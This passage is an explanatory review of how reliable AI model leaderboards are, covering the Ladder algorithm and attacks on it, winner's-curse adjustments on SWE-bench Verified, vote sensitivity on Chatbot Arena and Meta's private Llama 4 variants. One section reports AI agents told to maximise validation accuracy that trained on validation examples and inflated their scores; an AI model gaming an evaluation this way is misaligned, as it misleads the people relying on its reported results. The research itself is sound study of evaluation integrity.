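Blum and Hardt avoided these limits by asking for less. A leaderboard does not need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. They defined leaderboard error to match. In terms of accuracy, if A(i) is the true accuracy of submission i and R(t) is the best score on the board after t submissions, then:

leaderboard error = the largest value, over all t up to k, of | R(t) − max( A(1), …, A(t) ) |

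Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps this error small by publishing very little:

1. Choose a step size, such as two points.
2. Score each new submission on the secret test.
3. If the score beats the published best by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, leave the published best as it is and reveal nothing else.

For example, if the published best is 70%, a submission that scores 71.4% leaves it unchanged, while one that scores 72.8% raises it to 72%. To rank several teams, the organiser can run a separate Ladder for each team.

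The proof again counts possible histories. With a step of two points, the published best can rise only about 50 times, however many models developers submit. A list of when each rise happened and the new value describes a whole history. By Blum and Hardt's formula, that list takes about 1,100 bits for 10,000 submissions, whereas exact scores on 500 questions would take about 90,000 bits. Fewer possible histories mean fewer possible models, so Hoeffding's inequality works again with a tolerable margin.

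A smaller step makes the board more precise but lets more information out. With the best compromise, the leaderboard error is at most of order:

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

No method can do better than order √( log(k) / n ), even for models fixed in advance. Because of the cube root, greater precision requires many more questions. Zheng's rule of thumb, which ignores constants and logarithms, is 1,000 questions for a precision of 10 points and a million for one point. The full formula in Zheng's theorem gives higher numbers, such as about 18,000 questions for 100 submissions, a 10-point precision and 95% confidence.

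The Ladder does better in practice than these figures suggest. Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against a simulated board with 4,000 secret labels. When the board published every score to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, the final score was far too high. With the Ladder, the error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. Random guesses seldom beat the current record, and each new record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker soon stops learning. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as the original, so honest competitors would have lost little.

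### Attacks on the Ladder

The protection depends on knowing who is submitting. A competitor with M accounts can collect feedback from M separate Ladders, and Zheng's bound on the error grows with the cube root of M. If every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder is no better than an ordinary leaderboard. In 2015, a Baidu team did use several accounts to exceed the submission limit on the image benchmark ImageNet.

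Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that sets its own step size by testing whether a submission's lead over the previous best is larger than chance would explain. Zheng found a way to beat it by starting with a list that is half ones and half zeros, then swapping a single one with a single zero in each new submission. Two such lists agree on nearly every question, so the test accepts a gain of two correct answers as a real improvement, and the attacker gradually learns the answers.

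*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack on the original Ladder as well, using a set of easy questions whose answers the attacker already knows. The attacker gets most of them wrong at first and corrects a few at a time, which raises the total enough to trigger a new published score. Subtracting the known contribution of the easy questions reveals how a random list of answers scored on the rest. The attacker repeats this for many lists and combines them by majority vote. With a step of size s, the published score can rise only about 1/s times, so the attacker can test only on the order of 1/s lists, or about n^(1/3) for a step of order n^(−1/3). The resulting error is of order √(n^(1/3)/n) = n^(−1/3), so the Ladder's guarantee cannot be improved.

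Hardt responded by adding random noise, both when the algorithm compares a submission with the record and when it publishes a new record. This "Shaky Ladder" is differentially private, and its error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.4), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many questions, compared with eight times for the original Ladder and four times for ordinary sampling error. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly defeated the new attack. On a 500-question test, however, that standard deviation would be 13 points, enough to hide most of the differences a leaderboard is supposed to show. Hardt suspected that a better method exists, but proved that finding one would also mean beating the best known results for the general problem of adaptive data analysis.

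### Boards with more than one ranking

The Ladder assumes a single ranking, but most language-model leaderboards publish scores for several tasks, and users care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi studied what happens when users can weight the tasks as they like in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). Suppose one model scores 90% on mathematics and 10% on coding, the next scores 60% on both, and a third scores 10% on mathematics and 90% on coding. Each new model is the best so far under some weighting, so the leaderboard would publish a result for each. With many tasks, a very long series of models can set such records, and the leaderboard reveals information each time.

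For a fixed number of tasks and a fixed precision, the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for a single ranking. But if the number of tasks grows in proportion to that logarithm, the number of questions needed in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of submissions. A hundredfold increase in submissions would then require a test ten times as long. Allouah and Duchi's algorithm, the Frontier Ladder, publishes a noisy set of task scores only when a model beats all earlier ones by a clear margin under at least one weighting. It needs fewer questions when there are few tasks, but cannot avoid the square-root growth when there are many.

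They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. They submitted routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing models. They created thousands of random routers, used the published feedback to pick the promising ones, and combined those by majority vote. Under "total only" feedback, the leaderboard published a score only when a router set a new overall record. Under "task scores", it published a router's results unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions held back from the same benchmark.

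| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, total only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-back questions in any trial. The last row is the most relevant to open-weight models, because Hugging Face's board ranked only those. Allouah and Duchi stress that their attack is deliberate and that nobody knows how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. No ordinary developer would send 32,768 entries to a public board, but a developer with a copy of the questions and answers could run that many tests privately and see the result for every question.

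### Why ordinary development does less damage

The worst-case results allow for a developer who extracts as much information as possible from every score. Later re-tests of ImageNet and Kaggle entries found much less overfitting than the worst case, and researchers have proposed several reasons. Blum and Hardt observed that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) review other explanations in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may behave like far fewer different ones. Random guessing is less useful on questions with many possible answers than on yes/no questions. People also give more weight to recent results than to the full record of scores, so they use less of the available information.

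According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), researchers commonly tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on the test set. How much this can inflate a score depends on how strongly those settings affect accuracy, and they may matter less than developers hope.

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful training methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Each agent could see its scores on a validation set but not the data in it. Whenever an agent improved its best score, another agent summarised the method in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The reproduction matched the original result to within 5% for 38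 of 41 improvements. A method that fits into 32 tokens can carry very little information about individual test items.

The researchers also replaced the scores with a single bit, which told the agents only whether a model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. For 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and seven improvements, the basic formula guarantees a margin of error of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. For a 500-question benchmark, the margins are 7.5 and 14.9 points, which are too wide to confirm the small leads at the top of many leaderboards, even with feedback this limited.

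These agents had a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches and "let the metric decide". In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation data. At 38 of 102 improvement points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce the inflated results. The experiment changed both the instruction and the agents' access to data, and for some tasks it also used smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. It therefore cannot show how much of the overfitting came from the pressure to score highly, which we would need to know to judge the effect of prestige.

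### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees all assume that developers learn about the test only through its scores, which is not true when the test items are public. Someone who has the questions and answers can store them in a lookup table and score 100% with the first submission, so the number of submissions no longer limits the error. An organiser also cannot add noise or apply the Ladder, because developers can run a public benchmark on their own computers as often as they like, and nobody else knows how often they did.

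Accidental contamination also breaks the assumption, because the organiser's limits on the scores don't restrict what a model memorised in training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened in their own experiments, which used well-known public datasets. They argue against it on the grounds that their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best models, but say newly collected data would be a better check.

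A secret test avoids this problem if its items stay out of training data, but the guarantees also hold only if new questions come from the same population as the old ones. They therefore don't protect against training aimed at the benchmark, which can raise true accuracy on that population. Even a perfect Ladder on a test of school mathematics could show only how well a model does school mathematics in that format.

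## How much of a lead is sampling luck

Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case margin for any set of scores. A statistician who has every entrant's result on every task can estimate more closely how much luck contributed to a particular lead. Xu and colleagues did this for 14 benchmarks. They estimated that the top score was too high on all of them, and more than a point too high on half of them.

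### Why the top score is too high

A single model's score is unbiased, because its average over many possible sets of tasks equals the model's true accuracy. Sorting the scores selects for luck as well as ability, which produces the winner's curse. For each place k on the board, Xu and colleagues define the bias as:

bias(k) = the average, over many possible tests, of (score of the model in place k − that model's true accuracy)

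If two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% are tested on 500 tasks, the winner scores 51.5% on average, but its true accuracy averages only 50.3%. The worse model wins 43% of the time. If the true gap is ten points, the better model nearly always wins, and the winner's average score almost matches its true accuracy.

The bias is therefore largest where many entrants are close together, as they are at the top of most popular leaderboards. Among equally good models, those ranked near the top look better than they are and those near the bottom look worse. A developer who submits only the best-scoring of several private variants adds to the bias, because that choice also favors lucky scores.

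### Estimating the excess

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias with a bootstrap, a method that measures sampling error by drawing repeatedly from data already collected. For SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep all 173 entries' results for each task drawn.
2. Rank the entries on those tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same entry's score on all 500.
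4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73.

The last step is necessary because luck affects a test of 268 tasks more than one of 500. The same calculation gives an adjustment for second place, third place and so on.

Xu and colleagues used an m-out-of-N bootstrap, with N = 500 tasks and m = 268 tasks in each draw. They set m to 500^0.9, rounded down, before they looked at the results. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, which underestimates the bias when models are nearly tied because it treats chance gaps between their published scores as real differences in ability. With fewer tasks, the noise in each draw is large compared with those gaps, so nearly equal models change places more often.

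### Rank intervals and tiers on SWE-bench Verified

The snapshot dates from February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark for its new models that month, according to Hanks in *What Is SWE-bench?* The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with different agent software. The bootstrap lowers each score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. Because the entries tied, the 0.9 points is the average of the adjustments for first and second place. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points.

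The same draws show how secure each rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry, two tasks behind, came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues use the draws to give each entry a rank interval, which covers at least the middle 80% of the places it took. The interval runs from first to sixth for both leaders, and from fifth to 21st for the two entries tied in ninth place.

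They then group entries into tiers, starting from the top. An entry joins the current tier if its interval and those of all the tier's members share at least one place. Otherwise it starts a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 entries fall into the leading tier because all their intervals include sixth place. A buyer would have little statistical reason to choose the first of those 13 over the last.

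The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment. The comparison is rough, because the adjustment comes from the 2026 board and the old records also benefited from luck. Still, it suggests that many of the new records announced beat the previous one by only a few tasks.

Even a hidden, uncontaminated and honestly run test with 500 tasks could not reliably rank entries this close. The adjustment is therefore not evidence that any entry was contaminated or that its developer intended to mislead.

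SWE-bench also publishes a "Bash Only" board for comparing the models themselves. In Xu and colleagues' data, this board had 41 entries, with six models in the leading tier, and the adjustment for its leader was 1.1 points.

### Results on other benchmarks

Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On 12 of them, more than one model was in the leading tier. The table shows six examples. Tau2 tests customer-service agents, while AlpacaEval and WildBench use a language model to grade answers.

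| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted score | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

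The two largest adjustments are on tests with only 50 tasks. WildBench's adjustment is small, but its top two models are still in the same tier, so neither is a clear winner.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks randomly into halves 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and scored the winner on the other, so that luck in the first half could not raise its score. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score across the benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. It worked well for SWE-bench Verified, where the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, and less well for LiveBench's instruction-following test, where it fell from 7.83 to 3.22.

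A simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true accuracies were known, gave a similar result. The method reduced the average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21, while an ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. But the typical error in any one winner's score (the root mean squared error) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The method therefore removes most of the average advantage of coming first, but it can't be used to determine how lucky a particular winner was.

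### Assumptions about tasks and ties

The method's theory assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, separated by clear gaps, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. When real differences are about as large as the noise, the method can subtract too little or too much. In their two-model example with a ten-point gap, it subtracts 0.18 points although the true bias is below 0.01.

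Rank intervals can also be too wide, because a ranking on 268 tasks is noisier than one on 500. In the same example, the better model came first in 96.9% of the draws, but it would come first in about 99.9% of new 500-task tests.

A second assumption is that tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, and a model that knows one repository well may do better on all its tasks. When Xu and colleagues allowed results within each repository to be correlated, the adjustment for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to four. They call this a stress test because 12 groups are too few for a reliable estimate. On Tau2's telecom test, which has three groups of tasks, the same change raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

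The size of a tier also depends on how much certainty the reader wants. With 99% intervals instead of 80%, SWE-bench Verified's leading tier grows to 29 entries. The 0.9-point adjustment is less sensitive to such choices. It is probably conservative, because smaller values of m gave a larger adjustment for first place on all 14 benchmarks.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, found that model rankings on MMLU vary substantially from one subject to another. A different choice of subjects could therefore also change which model wins, even with thousands of questions.

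### Tasks needed to separate two models

Suppose a buyer wants to know which of two models is better and chose both before seeing the scores. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks required. If both models solve about a share p of the tasks, their results have a correlation of r and the true gap is g, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / g²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap when it exists.

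A realistic value for r is about 0.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. On most tests, including SWE-bench Verified, the variance of the difference between two models' results on a task was close to p(1 − p), which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5.

With r = 0.5, p = 0.792 and a gap of one percentage point, the formula gives about 12,900 tasks, 26 times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. It gives about 25,900 if the results are uncorrelated and about 5,200 if the correlation is 0.8. With r = 0.5 and 500 tasks, the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time is 5.1 points. The top seven entries in Xu and colleagues' snapshot are within 2.4 points of one another. A buyer who picks the leader after seeing the scores needs still more tasks, because luck tends to inflate the top score (the winner's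 curse).

Reducing the average excess in the top score is much easier than ranking close rivals. Xu and colleagues estimate that 631 tasks would reduce the expected excess on SWE-bench Verified to one point, and about 2,500 would reduce it to half a point.

Part of the noise comes from the models, which can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models, each with two kinds of agent software. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Xu and colleagues used one stored set of results for each entry, so they could not separate run-to-run luck from luck in the choice of tasks.

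Developers can reduce the variation between runs by averaging several of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. More runs make it clearer which model is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but they don't make those tasks more representative.

Averaging repeated runs helps more when varying answers cause more of the error than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from varying answers. If the ratio were exactly half on SWE-bench Verified, averaging many attempts at each task would cut the number of tasks needed from 12,900 to about 2,600, which is still five times the size of the benchmark.

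### How few votes can change a voting leaderboard

Voting leaderboards have far more data, but a few votes can still decide the order of closely rated models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings to confirm the change.

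Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also tests adding votes and reversing the outcomes of existing ones. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes, adding nine or removing five was enough to change the leader. Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two, but both searches use approximations and may miss the smallest set of votes that would change the leader. The table compares Huang and colleagues' removals with Oyarhoseini and colleagues' reversals on four leaderboards.

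| Board | Votes | Removals that change the leader | Reversals that change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (website code) | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

MT-bench's ranking is much more robust, although it is based on the fewest votes. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, so the gaps between neighbours may be larger.

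These counts describe the worst case, in which someone picks exactly the votes that matter most. Chance doesn't select votes that way, and when Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall Chatbot Arena ranking barely changed. The two GPT-4 versions were so close that calling either the leader meant little, but that does not make the whole ranking unreliable. Confidence intervals are a useful check, because swapping two neighbouring models so that their intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their ratings alone.

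A cheater could use the same calculations to choose which votes to cast. In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' tests, moving a chosen model into or out of a top group took about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for an earlier method.

Which models are on a leaderboard can affect the rankings more than individual votes do. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Retiring an old model can therefore change the ranks of the others even if those models stay the same.

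## Private variants and selective disclosure on voting leaderboards

A developer can raise its place on a voting leaderboard without interfering with any votes by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores best. Chatbot Arena let developers do this privately before a release, and a 2025 audit found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the months before Llama 4 launched. The gain depends on how many versions the developer enters, how many votes each receives and how close the rival models are.

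### Why extra entries pay

In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a voting leaderboard as a game between developers. Each developer has a set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. In practice, these could be near-copies, such as two versions saved at slightly different points in the same training run. In the game, visitors vote a fixed number of times on every pair of entries, and they vote exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the only source of error in the ranking is the limited number of votes.

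A developer in this game benefits only from first place, but it can compete in several rankings. One might cover all models, another only open-weight models, and another only models below a certain price. If the developer gives each ranking L a weight v(L), and the weights add up to one, then:

payoff = the sum of v(L) over all rankings L in which one of the developer's models comes first

A company has a reason to enter a model that cannot win overall if open-weight models are also ranked separately. OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025, for example, were weaker than its closed ones but could still compete for first place among open-weight models.

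When a developer enters another copy of its model, the copy collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. The copy also changes the competition for every other entry. This can help or hurt the developer, but the effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes. Hays and colleagues prove that, on a large enough leaderboard, a developer gains from another copy if the model has a real chance of winning rankings that matter to the developer and the developer also has a real chance of losing them. For example, if ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

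The researchers also ran simulations that treated Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true ones. On the coding, expert and multi-turn boards, where pairs of models averaged fewer than 30 votes, a single copy raised some models by about eight places. The gains were much smaller on the main text board, which has more votes per pair, and mostly disappeared for the very best and worst models.

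Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own entries in advance. The organiser would then cap each entry's score at the lowest score among the entries that its developer ranked above it. A lucky copy would help only if the developer had already ranked it first. In the simulations, this almost eliminated the benefit of copies.

Separate open-weight rankings complicate the proposal. A developer whose closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model might still rank the open-weight model first, because otherwise an unlucky score for the closed model could pull the open-weight model down. Applying the cap separately within each ranking removes that incentive.

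Every entry in the game becomes public, so the game does not cover private testing. It also leaves out developers who choose their next entry after seeing a score, and leaderboards that show some models more often than others. The theorem therefore covers a milder practice than the one on Chatbot Arena, where developers could also hide their losing entries.

### Competition and crowding at the top

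Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study developers who try to improve their models. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and mathematics, and developers differ in how efficiently they turn investment into ability. The payoff is:

payoff = weighted average chance of winning a vote against each rival − cost of the investment

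The main results describe equilibria, where no developer can gain by changing only its own investment. If all developers turn investment into ability in the same way, their models have the same mix of strengths in at least one equilibrium. If each developer has a lasting advantage in different skills, the models can stay distinct. In either case, their overall performance can converge if returns on investment diminish and developers who are behind in a skill still have room to improve it.

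Arena's ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026 are consistent with this. For each additional ten points by which a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next model improved by about 4.8 points more in that category. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-placed model shrank by 53%, and its advantage over the 50th shrank by 66%. Raman and colleagues note that these data do not show that the leaderboard caused the convergence.

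Their model leaves out luck and selective reporting, and it rewards a higher win rate, not a higher rank. It also assumes that investment improves the abilities on which AI models compete, so it does not cover a developer who learns to please voters without making its AI model more useful.

Private testing is more valuable when scores are close together, because a few lucky points move a model up more places. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported that two points separated seventh place from tenth in Arena's ranking for 16–22 November 2026. Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, was 22nd with 1,488 points. Ten more points would have put it somewhere between 11th and 18th, although a model that leads another by ten points would win only about 51% of their comparisons.

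### The 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 243 public models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and draws on about two million votes. Chatbot Arena's published data left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They prompted each anonymous model to name its developer and assigned it to a company if its answers were consistent.

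"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta on the main board, ten from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the board for image tasks. The counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about their own origin, which can be wrong. Meta was also preparing to launch Llama 4 during this period, which probably made its count unusually high compared with developers who launched models at other times.

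Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their open-weight models appeared in fewer comparisons than closed models did.

In March 2025, researchers tested the effect of multiple entries by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who can withhold the lower score still benefits from it. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That difference is a little larger than chance would usually produce, so part of it may be real.

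### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent. The top score will then be about two standard errors too high on average, which is the winner's curse within a single company. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents and has no ties, the standard error of its rating is roughly:

SE ≈ 347 / √n points, where n is the model's number of votes

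The table shows the average excess in the best score.

| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points | 8 points |

Chatbot Arena's operators ran their own simulation and found an excess of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. That is close to the 14 points in the table. Ties, which the formula ignores, would account for some of the difference.

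In practice, variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring one also brings a real gain. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The highest score would be about 46 points above the average variant's true rating, with around 35 of those points reflecting real quality and 11 reflecting luck. Further votes would remove only the part due to luck.

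Whether the 35 points are a distortion depends on what the reader wants from the ranking. The operators consider it part of a benchmark's purpose to help developers find their best model. But the chosen variant is the one Arena's visitors prefer, and a developer who chose by other tests might have released a different one. A reader looking for the best model for medical records or long documents learns little from the 35 points.

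### Fewer comparisons for open-weight models

Developers also collect data through private variants. When the Cohere researchers had three variants on the site instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The rate of data collection also varied widely among public models. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%.

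Over the whole period, closed models received 61.4% of the data and models with public weights received 38.6%. The latter share includes 8.9 percentage points for models the audit classes as fully open-source. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

Hosting can add to the difference. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. If another company hosted the model, as often happens with open weights, the developer had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample.

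The audit also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88–89% of models with public weights and 80% of closed ones. Some of these models had nearly disappeared for ordinary reasons, such as a host no longer offering them.

A retired model's rating can become outdated because visitors' questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model retired early was rated on fewer of the prompts that suited it. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers did not measure how many places real models gained or lost this way.

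### Training on arena data

The researchers tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to estimate how much the extra data could help. The training runs were the same length, but Chatbot Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. Each copy then answered the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a fixed test made from difficult Arena prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

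| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. This shows that training on arena data can greatly improve a model's results on similar questions when another model is the judge, but not how many rating points the model would gain from human voters.

The MMLU scores are weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because a model could get better at open-ended conversation in general without improving on a multiple-choice test. Testing on conversations from another source would have been a better check.

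Some Arena prompts also repeat from month to month. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with one month's prompts therefore has some of the next month's test, even though visitors can ask anything they like. The audit does not establish which developers trained on such data.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model on 5 April 2025, and a version of Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Users were confused because the model they had downloaded did not seem better than those ranked below it. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the ranked version was slightly different from the public one, and that Meta had "optimized" it "for conversationality". Meta's launch post did attribute the score to an experimental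 chat version, but readers could easily miss the distinction.

Within days, the operators wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They said Meta should have made clearer that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons, promised to update their rules and added the downloadable version to the site. TechCrunch reported on 11 April that the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

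Luck in choosing among 27 variants is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. In the Cohere experiment, four other models fell within a gap of 17 points, and nine within a gap of 38. The main cause was presumably that the two versions of Maverick were different models. Meta had tuned the higher-ranked version for the preferences that the leaderboard measures, and the public could not download it.

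Meta's staff gave differing accounts. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied in April 2025 that the company had trained on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. His denial does not settle the Arena dispute, because a developer can tune a model to please voters without training on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not lead that team, but his statement fits the operators' account of Maverick.

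### The operators' reply and the revised audit

Arena's operators disputed much of the audit's first version in a published response. The researchers later revised their paper. The table compares the two sides' positions.

| Subject | First version of the audit | Operators' reply | Revised audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models' share | 8.8% | 40.9%, once Llama, Gemma and similar models count | 29.7% open-weight plus 8.9% open-source, or 38.6% |
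| Gain from private tests | 100 points or more | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then falling towards zero | About 50 points for 20 variants |
| Identical copies | Substantially different scores | Overlapping confidence intervals | "Notable differences", now with intervals |
| Access to private tests | A few large developers benefit | Open to every developer, within capacity | Claim kept |
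| Policy on private tests | Unstated | Public since March 2024 | Claim kept |
| Training on arena data | 112% gain | A fixed test with an AI judge, not human votes | Gain stated for ArenaHard |

The two sides now almost agree on the share of data that went to open models, but they still differ on the gain from private testing, partly because they measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the first simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that it mixed luck with real differences between variants. The revised simulation uses the Bradley–Terry model, but its variants still differ in quality, so its 50-point estimate does not measure luck alone. A summary box in the revised paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants, which does not match the main text.

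The operators point out that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including image models, in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI tested. This is evidence that no rule excluded Cohere from private testing. They also argue that large companies submit more variants because they build more models. But even if private testing is open to everyone, it favours developers who know about it and can afford to build dozens of variants. The audit found no academic laboratory using it.

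Calling the policy "unstated" also seems only partly accurate. Arena's rules had described private testing since March 2024, but in its reply Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

The operators also defended showing some models more often, saying they favour the best models, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience. That is a reasonable aim for a free chat service, but the practice gives leading developers more data.

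### Changes to the rules

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* records the first changes. The site kept a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025, and promised that from 1 July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce the ranking. The policy also stated that all developers could test multiple variants before release.

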